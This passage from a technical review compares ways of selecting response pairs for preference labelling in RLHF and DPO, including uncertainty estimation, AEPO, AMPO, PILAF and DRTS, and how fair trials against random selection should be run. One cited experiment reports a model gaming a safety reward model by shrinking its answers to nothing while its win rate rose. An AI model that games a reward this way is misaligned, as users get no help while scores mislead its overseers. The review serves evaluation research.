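| 1. Generate a pool | One model or several; how many responses per prompt | Most responses are near-copies |
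| 2. Represent the responses | Text embeddings, reward model features or gradients | Pairs that count as near-copies get lopsided votes |
| 3. Estimate reward and uncertainty | Ensemble or Laplace approximation | Confident predictions turn out wrong |
| 4. Select the option set | Which score to maximise | The selected responses share a source, length or format |
| 5. Collect labels | People or a judge model | Raters contradict their own earlier answers |
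| 6. Update | Which models to retrain, and how often | Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs doesn't rise |
| 7. Repeat | Whether to generate new responses | Every round selects the same kind of response |

### Building the pool

Melikidze and colleagues ran this loop on their pool of 30 models, taking the prompts in batches and starting with no labels. To vary the responses further, they told each model to follow a principle drawn at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. With 60,000 prompts, this produces 1.8 million responses for 60,000 comparisons, and they acknowledge that it takes substantial computation. That computation is easy to justify when experts make the comparisons, but when a judge model makes them, generating the responses may take more computation than judging them. They suggest that future work choose which models to use before generating responses.

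### Describing how responses differ

A text embedding is a vector from a general-purpose model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings need no labels, so they are available in the first round. However, a small difference in meaning can make a large difference in value. Two medical answers that differ only in where the decimal point falls in the dose may have almost the same embedding, but an expert would strongly prefer the correct one.

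The features in a reward model's last layer reflect what earlier raters cared about, so they may separate those two answers better, but they can miss qualities that no label has covered yet. Gradients, which Vu and colleagues use, show how training on a pair would change the model's parameters. This is closest to what the developer wants to know, but gradients take the most computation.

The choice of similarity measure may matter less than using one at all. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, tested their selection method with embeddings, a count of overlapping words and phrases (BLEU), and a learned similarity score (BLEURT). The resulting language models received average scores of 1,152, 1,145 and 1,185 from a separate reward model, compared with 1,059 for random selection.

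### Estimating uncertainty

The usual method is an ensemble on a *frozen backbone*. The backbone is a large language model whose weights stay fixed, so the developer computes each response's features only once. Several small networks, called heads, each predict a reward from those features. The mean of their predictions is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Each head starts from different random weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, training penalises large changes from those starting weights, so the heads' predictions continue to differ where the labels don't determine the reward.

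This method can overstate uncertainty because comparisons don't fix the absolute level of reward. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both score the first response 1 higher than the second, but the standard deviation for each response is 3.5. *RewardUQ* adds a second penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step. A designer can also measure how much the difference between the two rewards varies across heads, which is zero here.

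The *Laplace approximation* needs only one head. Training finds the weights that fit the labels best, but nearby weights may fit almost as well. The approximation represents the belief about the weights as a normal distribution centred on the best fit. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. For a head that takes a weighted sum of the features, the inverse of its covariance matrix is

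H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where λ sets how confident the starting belief is. The rest is the information matrix from the previous section, summed over past comparisons. For a new pair with feature difference g, the uncertainty about the difference in reward is √(gᵀH⁻¹g).

With a single feature, λ = 1 and evenly matched pairs whose responses differ by one unit, n comparisons give H = 1 + n/4. The uncertainty starts at 1, and halving it takes 12 comparisons. Halving it again takes another 48.

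Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the approximation to the last layer of a reward model with 70 million parameters. That layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, compared with about 5 quadrillion for the whole network. To form a pair, they draw one set of weights from the belief and take the response that scores highest under it. The second response is either another strong one or the one whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, and a setting controls the balance between the two. After 1,400 labels from a model, their reward model predicted 59.7% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were random. Both results are weak, since guessing would get 50%.

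*RewardUQ* compares four kinds of estimate on three training datasets and finds no consistent winner. The choice of backbone made more difference. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when it came from a model already trained to predict preferences. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. This makes sense, because a head can use only what the frozen features contain. An existing reward model is therefore the better starting point, although in an expert field its earlier training may not cover what the experts care about. (*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better selection.)

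Some methods don't use a separate uncertainty estimate. Of those compared in *CoAct* (2026), one selects prompts for which the language model's own predictions have high entropy, and another selects pairs on which the model's preference is close to even. Both take little computation, but the second can select nearly identical responses.

### When the estimates are overconfident

An overconfident reward model can prevent its own mistakes from being corrected. Suppose raters would like answers with legal citations, but the model gives those answers a low reward with very little uncertainty. A rule that selects promising responses won't show them to raters, and neither will a rule that selects uncertain ones, so the model never receives the labels that would correct its mistake.

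An ensemble can be overconfident even when its heads started far apart, because they all share a backbone. If the frozen features don't show whether a calculation is correct, no head can account for correctness, and their agreement is mistaken for certainty. The Laplace approximation can be overconfident for a different reason. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as some earlier work did, to reduce the computation needed for updates. This overstates how much information lopsided comparisons provide, as the previous section explained, so the uncertainty shrinks too fast.

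A designer can test for overconfidence with *RewardUQ*'s method. The designer gives each response an interval, its estimated reward plus or minus β times its uncertainty, and counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The designer then checks how often confident predictions are wrong on fresh labels, and raises β if it happens too often. Larger models still need this test, since *RewardUQ* found diminishing returns from model size and attributes them to overconfidence in the larger models.

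### AEPO: diverse and representative responses

Jinnai and Honda's method, annotation-efficient preference optimisation (AEPO), needs no reward estimates, so a developer can use it before collecting any labels. It selects k responses from a pool of N. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two responses, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and let D(x) be the sum of x's distances to the rest of the pool, divided by N. For pairs, AEPO picks the x and y that maximise

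λ × d(x, y) − D(x) − D(y)

The last two terms favour responses that are typical of the pool, on the theory that learning about a typical response teaches the most about the others. The first term keeps the two responses apart, and λ sets the balance. For each prompt, the algorithm is:

1. Generate N responses and compute their embeddings.
2. Calculate the objective for every pair (8,128 pairs when N is 128) and take the highest.
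3. Ask the rater which of the two is better.

For larger sets, Jinnai and Honda suggest greedy selection. Its 63% guarantee doesn't apply here because the diversity term lacks diminishing returns. The first response adds no diversity, while the second adds its full distance from the first. Jinnai and Honda present the whole objective as a heuristic.

The exact results come from an earlier version, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024). Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter model by DPO on labels from one reward model, then used a different reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's. The main comparison was with *West-of-N*, which labels all N responses to a prompt and keeps the best and the worst, so it had to use fewer prompts to stay within the same number of labels.

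| Selection | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| West-of-4, half the prompts | 58.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| West-of-8, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |

AEPO gained about three points over random selection on two datasets and almost nothing on the third. With a second judge, AEPO scored slightly below random selection on helpfulness, 59.5% against 60.7%. Labelling all 128 responses to every AlpacaFarm prompt gave 67.3% but took 64 times as many labels.

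With λ = 0, AEPO scored 55.3% on AlpacaFarm, worse than random selection, because the most typical responses in a pool tend to resemble each other. When the task was to paraphrase a sentence about cold weather, AEPO picked two identical sentences.

The advantage also depended on the training settings. In a single run where DPO adjusted more parameters, AEPO scored higher than random selection with one judge (63.6% to 59.3%) and lower with another (64.4% to 66.0%). In the most realistic test, on Japanese commonsense morality, AEPO performed better overall. People had labeled whether each act was wrong, and a language model judged whether each response agreed with those labels. People didn't compare responses in any of the experiments.

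### AMPO: one good response and several bad ones

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Ampo*, select from a model's own outputs after a reward model has scored all of them. Active multi-preference optimisation (AMPO) therefore saves training computation, not labels. For each prompt, the model writes 32 responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the response to imitate, and the method chooses k others as examples to avoid. Training then raises the probability of the first relative to the rest. Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the bad examples:

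- *Bottom-k* takes the k lowest scores.
- *Coreset* sorts the responses into k clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scoring response in each.
- *Opt-Select* takes the set S that minimises a coverage cost.

The coverage cost is

Σ e^(r̄ − rᵢ) × (distance from response i to the nearest member of S)

where the sum runs over all the responses, rᵢ is the score of response i, and r̄ is the average score. A low-scoring response has a large weight, so the cost is low when each bad response has an example to avoid close by. An exact solver can find the best set. A faster algorithm starts with a random set and swaps one member at a time for an outsider until no swap lowers the cost. Its final cost is at most five times the minimum.

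Gupta and colleagues also give a theorem that the set with the lowest cost maximises expected reward. It assumes that once a response has zero probability, the probability of any other response is at most a constant times its distance from the first. The theorem seems weaker than it sounds, because a model that always gives the top response satisfies this limit whichever bad examples the designer picks, and no model could have a higher expected reward. The cost is better understood as a limit on how much probability might remain on poor responses. The weights are also fairly even. With scores between 0 and 1, the worst possible response counts only 2.7 times as much as the best, so Opt-Select mainly selects for coverage.

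They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with an adjustment for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions. Language models judged the answers in both.

| Training examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (SimPO, another training method) | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| Bottom-k | 50.8% | 35.3% |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 39.4% |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% |

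The comparison with SimPO doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the training loss and the number of responses also change. Comparing Coreset with Bottom-k is fairer, and suggests that variety among the bad examples adds 1.6 points on one benchmark and 4.1 on the other. Opt-Select, the rule with the theorem, came second. Gupta and colleagues didn't report results for randomly chosen bad examples, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the selection rule. To save human labels with AMPO, a designer would have to replace the scores with predictions and show raters only the selected responses, which would be a different experiment.

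### Six responses and four rules

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the rules differ. A tenant asks what to do about broken heating, and the pool has six responses.

| Response | Predicted reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A: a list of practical steps | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B: the same list, reworded | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| C: a letter to send to the landlord | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| D: a summary of housing law | 0.3 | 0.9 |
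| E: long quotations from housing law | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| F: housing law with court cases | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A and B have a similarity of 0.95. C has a similarity of 0.5 to A and 0.45 to B. Among the legal answers, D has a similarity of 0.9 to both E and F, and E and F have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. The similarity between any legal answer and any other answer is 0.2. The belief about the rewards is a normal distribution with these similarities as its correlations, so learning that raters like one response raises the estimates for similar ones.

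"Coverage" here means the smallest sum of the distances from each of the six responses to its nearest selected response. EUS is the average utility of the response that a rater who makes no mistakes would pick. It comes from the formula for pairs given earlier. The information column uses the Bradley-Terry model.

| Rule | Pair | EUS | Total distance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top reward | A, B | 2.03 | 2.90 | less than 0.01 bits |
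| Highest uncertainty | E, F | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.09 bits |
| Coverage | A, D | 2.01 | 0.75 | 0.08 bits |
| Greedy EUS | A, C | 2.25 | 2.45 | 0.14 bits |

Asking raters to compare A and B, the two responses with the highest rewards, would yield little information. Their rewards will almost certainly rise or fall together, so the uncertainty about the difference between them is only 0.16.

Comparing the two most uncertain responses, E and F, has a similar problem. Most of the uncertainty about them is about whether raters like legal answers at all, and a comparison between two legal answers can't resolve that. The uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is 0.8, but it would be 2.05 if the rewards were independent.

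Coverage picks the most central response from each group. It ignores reward, so A's 81% chance of winning doesn't affect its choice. AEPO with λ = 1 and Opt-Select with one bad example pick the same pair. With λ = 0, AEPO would pick D and either E or F, which are both legal answers.

Greedy EUS starts with A, the best single response. It then adds C, which raises the EUS the most, from 2.00 to 2.25, because C is nearly as good as A on average and different enough that it might well be better. Adding B instead would raise the EUS to 2.03, D to 2.01, E to 2.11 and F to 2.06. In this case, the greedy pair is also the best of all 15 pairs.

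The most informative pair is C and E, at 0.25 bits, but none of the four rules selects it. A designer who wants a general reward model would ask raters to compare those two. For DPO, the pair A and D may be more useful because the gap between them is clear, as the Olmo 3 team's experience suggests.

Underestimating uncertainty can change which responses are selected. If the estimated uncertainty for C were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the EUS of A and C would fall to 2.04, and greedy selection would pair A with the response containing long quotations from housing law instead of C. If every uncertainty were half as large, greedy selection would still choose A and C, but the apparent gain from adding C would fall from 0.25 to 0.07, so a designer who stops adding responses when the gain is small would stop too early.

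### Collecting labels and updating

The selected pairs aren't typical of the pool, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy in general. Part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, is worth reserving for randomly drawn pairs used only for testing. These pairs can also reveal confident mistakes about responses that the selection rule never picks.

After each batch, Melikidze and colleagues retrain their ensemble on all the labels collected so far. They use the ensemble only to select pairs, and they train the final reward model separately. Cercola and colleagues update after every 200 labels.

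If the developer also trains the language model between batches, the old pool gradually stops resembling what the model writes, so the next round needs new responses.

### PILAF: generating better pairs

From the second round on, a developer can change how the model generates the pairs instead of filtering a large pool. In *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), the current model generates both responses as usual half the time. The other half, an optimistic version of the model generates one response and a conservative version generates the other. The optimistic version multiplies each response's probability by e^r, where r is the reward that the DPO formula given earlier assigns to that response, and the conservative version multiplies it by e^(−r). Both versions then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

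The reason for this mixture lies in how DPO learns. Let z be the difference in r between two responses, and p the chance of the first winning that z implies. If z is slightly wrong, the correction from one comparison is proportional to the error times p(1 − p). Lopsided pairs therefore get small corrections, even though an error in their gap matters just as much to the average reward. In the exact version of PILAF, the frequency of a pair, compared with ordinary sampling, is proportional to

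1 + ½(e^z + e^(−z)) = 1 / (2p(1 − p))

This cancels the factor p(1 − p). A pair with a gap of 4 gets a fourteenth of the correction of an evenly matched pair, but its frequency rises 14 times as much. Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a second-order error, the average update then points in the direction that most increases the raters' true reward minus the penalty for drift.

The practical version simplifies the method by fixing the mixture at half and half and applying the change one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If h and h₀ are the scores that the current and starting models give to the possible next tokens, the optimistic version uses (1 + β)h − βh₀ and the conservative version uses (1 − β)h + βh₀. With β = 0.1, the optimistic version multiplies the probability of a token that the current model finds twice as likely as the starting model did by 2^0.1, or about 1.07,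 before rescaling. Over 100 such tokens, these factors multiply to about 1,000.

On average, PILAF takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate a pair as ordinary sampling, because the altered versions need both models. It uses the same number of labels. Generating eight responses and showing raters the two that DPO rates best and worst takes four times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

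Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human raters. In a second round of DPO, PILAF reached an average reward of −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling and −10.13 for choosing the best and worst of eight responses. The model trained with PILAF also drifted less from the starting model (25.0, compared with 35.2 and 32.4). PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which would save around 40% of the labels. When the model received new labels at every training step, PILAF and ordinary sampling reached nearly the same reward (−4.88 and −4.96), but the model again drifted less with PILAF.

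The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and its labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the theory assumes. Human raters may find the lopsided pairs easy and the extra labeling dull. PILAF also has no effect in the first round, when the current model and the starting model are the same and r is zero for every response. A developer with no labels yet would need something like AEPO for that round.

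## Testing selection against random choice

The trials of OGC-DPO and PILAF used the same reward models to supply the labels and to grade the results. Other trials tested selection more strictly, and their results conflict on whether it helps. Much of the conflict comes from how each team set up its comparison.

### What a fair test needs

The control arm should draw pairs at random from the same pool of responses, for the same prompts, and change nothing else. Guo, Li and colleagues left this arm out of the most striking comparison in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025). They trained a Llama model by DPO on a selected tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts, and it won 34.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after an adjustment for length. The same model trained on the whole dataset won 32.5%. If most of the dataset is redundant, a random tenth might have done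 nearly as well as the selected tenth, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection helped.

The arms also need equal label budgets, and the budget has to include everything the judge reads. If a rule pairs the best response with the worst, the judge has to read the whole pool. The comparison should also count computation, since selection usually means generating and scoring many responses that nobody will label.

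Each arm needs several complete runs, from the first selection to the final evaluation, because training results vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation of the win rate between runs is 3 points. With three runs per arm, the difference in average win rate would have to be about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. For comparison, AEPO's gains over random selection were about 3 points.

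Tuning can also bias the comparison. If a team tries twelve equally good settings of its method and reports the best result, that result will on average be 1.6 standard deviations too high. Random selection has no settings to tune, so it gets no such advantage. The team can avoid this bias by tuning on one set of tests and reporting results from another.

Finally, the reward model that labels the training data shouldn't also evaluate the result. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety. On a sample of 16 prompts, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the model's win rate according to Beaver rose from 50% to over 70%. Empty answers are harmless, so a safety model can score them highly, and the win rate alone would have made the run look like a success.

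### Thirty models and one pair per prompt

The ActiveUltraFeedback trial by Melikidze and colleagues meets most of these conditions. Every selection rule chose one pair per prompt from the same pool of responses by 30 models. The judge, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter model by DPO on each rule's dataset and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), avoidance of common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

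The rules that use predictions start from an interval, r ± βσ, where r is a response's estimated reward and σ is its uncertainty. *RewardUQ*'s test for overconfidence uses the same kind of interval.

- *InfoMax* shows the pair whose winner is most uncertain, meaning that the interval for the probability of one beating the other is widest. It ignores quality.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws a random value from each response's interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response comes top.
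- *MaxMinLCB* takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival it is least sure of beating.
- *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) takes the highest response in one set of draws and the lowest in another.
- *DeltaUCB* takes the pair with the largest gap that the intervals allow, which is r(A) − r(B) + β(σ(A) + σ(B)).

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find large gaps in quality. In the earlier example of six answers about broken heating, with β = 1, DeltaUCB would pair the letter to the landlord (C) with the court cases (F), because the gap between them could be as large as 4. DRTS would usually pair one of the three practical answers with one of the three legal ones. Double Thompson sampling would usually show two practical answers. InfoMax would pick E and F, the two most uncertain legal answers.

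The table shows the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses, and the gains over the untrained model, which scored 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
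| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best with worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Fixed large and small model | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended. But they paired these with other excellent responses, and the trained model learned less than it did from random pairs.

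InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, old models, because their quality was erratic. It also measures the uncertainty of a pair crudely, by adding the uncertainties of the two answers. For answers E and F, it adds 1.5 and 1.4 to get 2.9, although the answers are so alike that the uncertainty about their difference is only 0.8. Its poor result for DPO is therefore weak evidence against rules that measure the uncertainty about the difference directly.

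### How well the gains hold up

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for over half of DRTS's lead on the four benchmarks. Without it, DRTS's average gain is still 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

Melikidze and colleagues repeated selection and training with five random seeds for their two new rules. DRTS's average gain on the four benchmarks fell to 0.114 and DeltaUCB's to 0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both are still more than twice random selection's 0.046. But on RewardBench 2, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection's single run. The headline figures of 0.312 and 0.339 were apparently due to luck or better tuning. For each rule, the team had tried up to twelve combinations of settings and chosen one based on results on these same benchmarks. DRTS's results on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.025, so taking the best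 of twelve would by itself add about 0.04.

They also tested the methods on three other collections of prompts. On all three, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained at least twice as much as random selection on the four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, DeltaUCB scored 0.023 to 0.039 higher than random selection, while DRTS scored higher on two collections and lower on the third. So selection clearly improved the language models trained with DPO, and it probably helped reward models a little.

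The choice of training method mattered at least as much. IPO and SimPO use the same kind of comparisons as DPO, but each has a different loss.

| Gain on four benchmarks | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Switching from DPO to SimPO improved results with random pairs more than selecting pairs did under DPO. With SimPO, DRTS beats random selection by 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between SimPO runs.

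The trial's best-known claim is that, with DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB trained a better model than 60,000 random pairs. Someone committed to DPO would indeed need far fewer labels, but random pairs do unusually badly with that method. With the other two methods, the new rules still reached their best results with far fewer labels, while random selection needed a large dataset to get close. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, a third fewer than the full dataset, to match the results of training without selection.

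For DPO there is an even cheaper option. Always pairing the same large model with the same small one gave the highest score of all, 0.137, without any labels. A developer who only wants to improve a model by DPO on common topics should therefore compare a selection method with this rule as well as with random choice. (The rule did less well with IPO and SimPO.)

Selection saves money if people label the pairs, but not if an AI judge does. Generating all 1.8 million responses took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them with an AI judge took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. If every response takes the same computation, 10,000 selected pairs need about 112 GPU-hours including judging, nearly all of it to generate thirty responses per prompt. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so 60,000 random pairs would need about 80. If people charge at least a dollar per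 comparison, labelling 50,000 fewer pairs saves at least $50,000.

DRTS also needs bad responses to choose from. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090, so a developer can drop two thirds of the models and keep most of the benefit, as long as some weak ones remain.

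### When every response comes from the same model

Oh and colleagues tested selection on a pool with much less variety. The model being trained wrote all the responses, and new labels arrived as training went on. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three seeds for each setting. Their labellers ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5.

Their selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's output has the highest entropy, then selects for labeling the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO assigns. They call the method uncertainty-based, but the second step favors pairs for which the model is already confident which response is better.

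Random choice had a higher average win rate than selection in 17 of 27 combinations of dataset, labeller and model, including all six with GPT-5 labellers. The largest difference among those six was for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to be harmless. It won 85.1% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66.4% after training on selected ones. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection gives no consistent gain, which understates these results. The labeller also judged the win rates, but that flaw affects both methods.

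Selection seemed to prevent some large drops in general benchmark scores. On harmlessness with Beaver's labels, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points across seven general benchmarks with random pairs and none with selected pairs. The standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two hardly changing. Over all 27 combinations, the average fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random selection and three with the selection rule. Since each case may reflect only one or two failed runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Stopping a run when its general benchmark scores start to fall would protect against these drops more directly.

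Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it. The extra time is a good argument against selection when a model supplies the labels, but it matters much less with human raters. If a cycle covers one batch of 64 pairs, selection adds under three seconds per label, far less than a rater needs to read two responses.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models, took prompts from only two sources and, most importantly, tested only one selection rule. That rule may suit DPO poorly, because the update gives little weight to comparisons whose outcomes the model already predicts. DRTS also selects for large gaps, but it measures them with a separate reward model, so the language model may still learn a lot from those comparisons.

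The pools differ even more. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some terrible answers that DRTS can select. A single model's answers to a prompt are more alike, so a random pair may be about as useful as any other. The two trials are therefore compatible. Selection helped DPO a great deal when the pool was varied and the rule sought large gaps in quality, but not when the responses all came from one model and the rule relied on that model's own evaluations.

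### Near-ties against large gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue on theoretical grounds that near-ties are the most informative comparisons, which seems to contradict the success of large gaps. Their goal is a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair in the pool.

For each pair, let m be the estimated difference in reward and D its margin of error. If |m| is greater than D, the winner is already clear, however wide the margin is. Their practical rule therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

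D − |m|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 and a margin of 2, and another has a difference of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. A rule that reduces uncertainty in general would choose the first pair because its margin is wider. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second, whose winner is still in doubt. The rule also avoids pairing near-copies, because two responses with almost the same features have a very small D.

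Stopping questions about a pair once its winner is clear can save many answers. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, and the responses differ by 1 in 99 of them and by 0.1 in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 takes about 20 answers to reach twice its standard error, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600. A designer who asks about every pair equally often until all the winners are clear needs about 160,000 answers, while one who stops asking about each pair once its winner is clear needs about 3,600. In general, for d unrelated pairs with a smallest difference of ε, Zhao and Jun prove that the number of answers grows as d/ε² for a standard rule based on uncertainty alone and as d + 1/ε² for their rule, ignoring logarithmic factors.

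But nearly half of those 3,600 answers compare a single pair of responses that are almost equally good. A language model that learned the wrong preference for that pair would lose only 0.1 in reward. Zhao and Jun would reply that a reward model should do more than pick a winner, and that measures based on the best response don't count mistakes about the rest. This is fair, but it doesn't show that every mistake matters equally.

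For each prompt, Guo and colleagues sample five responses, use a reward model to predict the probability that each would beat each of the others, and calculate the variance V of those probabilities around 50%. V is close to zero when every pair is a near-tie and approaches 0.25 when every pair is lopsided. They prove that the average DPO update from a prompt can be no larger than a constant times the cube root of V.

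The proof divides the pairs by how far their probabilities are from 50%. Pairs within a distance c contribute at most K₁c, because answers to near-ties push the model in opposite directions about equally often. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share V/c² of pairs are further away, and these contribute at most K₂V/c². The sum K₁c + K₂V/c² is smallest when c is proportional to the cube root of V, and the limit is then proportional to it as well. A prompt with a V of 0.002 thus has a limit one fifth as high as a prompt with 0.25. (This is only an upper limit. It shows that prompts full of near-ties can't teach much on average, but not that the other prompts will teach something useful.)

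Guo and colleagues trained each of two models on the half of the prompts with the highest V and, separately, on a random half. The models trained on the selected half did better in all eight comparisons, across two sets of prompts and two benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. For every prompt they used the responses that a reward model scored best and worst, so the gain came from choosing prompts. They describe the labels in their experiment with a tenth of the data as human, but an AI produced UltraFeedback's labels.

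### Whether reward models need different data

These results could be consistent with each other if reward models learn most from close comparisons and language models learn most from lopsided ones. In that case, the rules with the largest gaps in Melikidze and colleagues' table should have produced the best language models and the worst reward models.

The prediction about language models holds for DPO. The four rules with an average gap above 1.5 points gained more than 0.11 on the benchmarks, and those with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05. The prediction about reward models fails because, apart from the fixed couple, the rules with the largest gaps also produced the best reward models and those with the smallest gaps produced the worst.

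Lack of variety seems to have hurt the reward models. The fixed couple's pairs differed enough in quality but always came from the same two models, while double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB rarely selected bad responses. Random selection, which draws from the full range of responses, did well.

In the trial by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, D-optimal design beat both choosing the largest gaps and choosing near-ties. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses that one language model gave to the same prompt, and how good its top choice was. Telling such responses apart is subtler than recognising a bad answer from a much weaker model, so it makes sense that moderate gaps helped more. A designer should therefore consider which responses the reward model will have to judge, as Ellis and colleagues recommended for choosing a score.

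The two uses differ more clearly in what they need from the label. A label that could have been predicted adds little information, but DPO can still learn from the contrast between the responses in a lopsided pair. The fixed couple shows that such pairs may not need a rater. Experts could therefore label only the pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and the reward model trained on their labels could supply the lopsided pairs for DPO.

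Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, refine the first half of this plan. Their method uses comparisons to learn only the differences in reward that matter for improving the language model. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible responses, they prove that the total reward lost over T rounds grows no faster than T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)), where β here sets the balance between seeking reward and staying close to the starting model. With β = 1, this rate is T^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

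Zhao and Jun say it is still unclear how a better reward model affects the language model trained with it. As a partial test, they had their reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models judged the choices and, on average, preferred those made under the near-tie rule to those made under five alternatives, including random selection. Some of the differences were within the margin of error.

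### Efficient exploration at scale

A team at Google DeepMind has built a system that divides the work this way. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs could improve a reward model considerably, but they kept the language model fixed. They used a version of double Thompson sampling, a method that did worse than random pairs when Melikidze and colleagues tested it. The method concentrates on the best responses, so its value probably depends on whether the test measures success at finding them.

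The successor study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trains both models as answers arrive. For each of 64 prompts, the current language model, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks then predicts the winner of every pair, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. Like BALD, this rule favors pairs on which the networks disagree, so pairs of near-copies score low. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the highest-scoring pair was "positive" against "Neutral", and the lowest was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

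The labels train the reward model. The language model then learns from the labelled pair and from the two responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to 64 other prompts that have no labels. So the labels go to uncertain pairs, and much of the language model's training uses pairs with a large gap in score.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues' system matched ordinary training on 200,000. They call this a tenfold gain in data efficiency, but the gain can't all be attributed to selection. Ordinary training in this comparison collects every label on the starting model's responses before training begins, while their system keeps collecting labels on the improving model's responses. Their system also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents the collapse they saw in earlier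 methods of this kind.

They included the right control, an arm with the same continuous updates that shows raters two of the 16 responses at random. The system with selection performed better than this arm, and they report that continuous learning and selection each brought a large gain. But the tenfold figure is for the whole system, so someone who already updates both models continuously should expect a smaller gain from adding selection.

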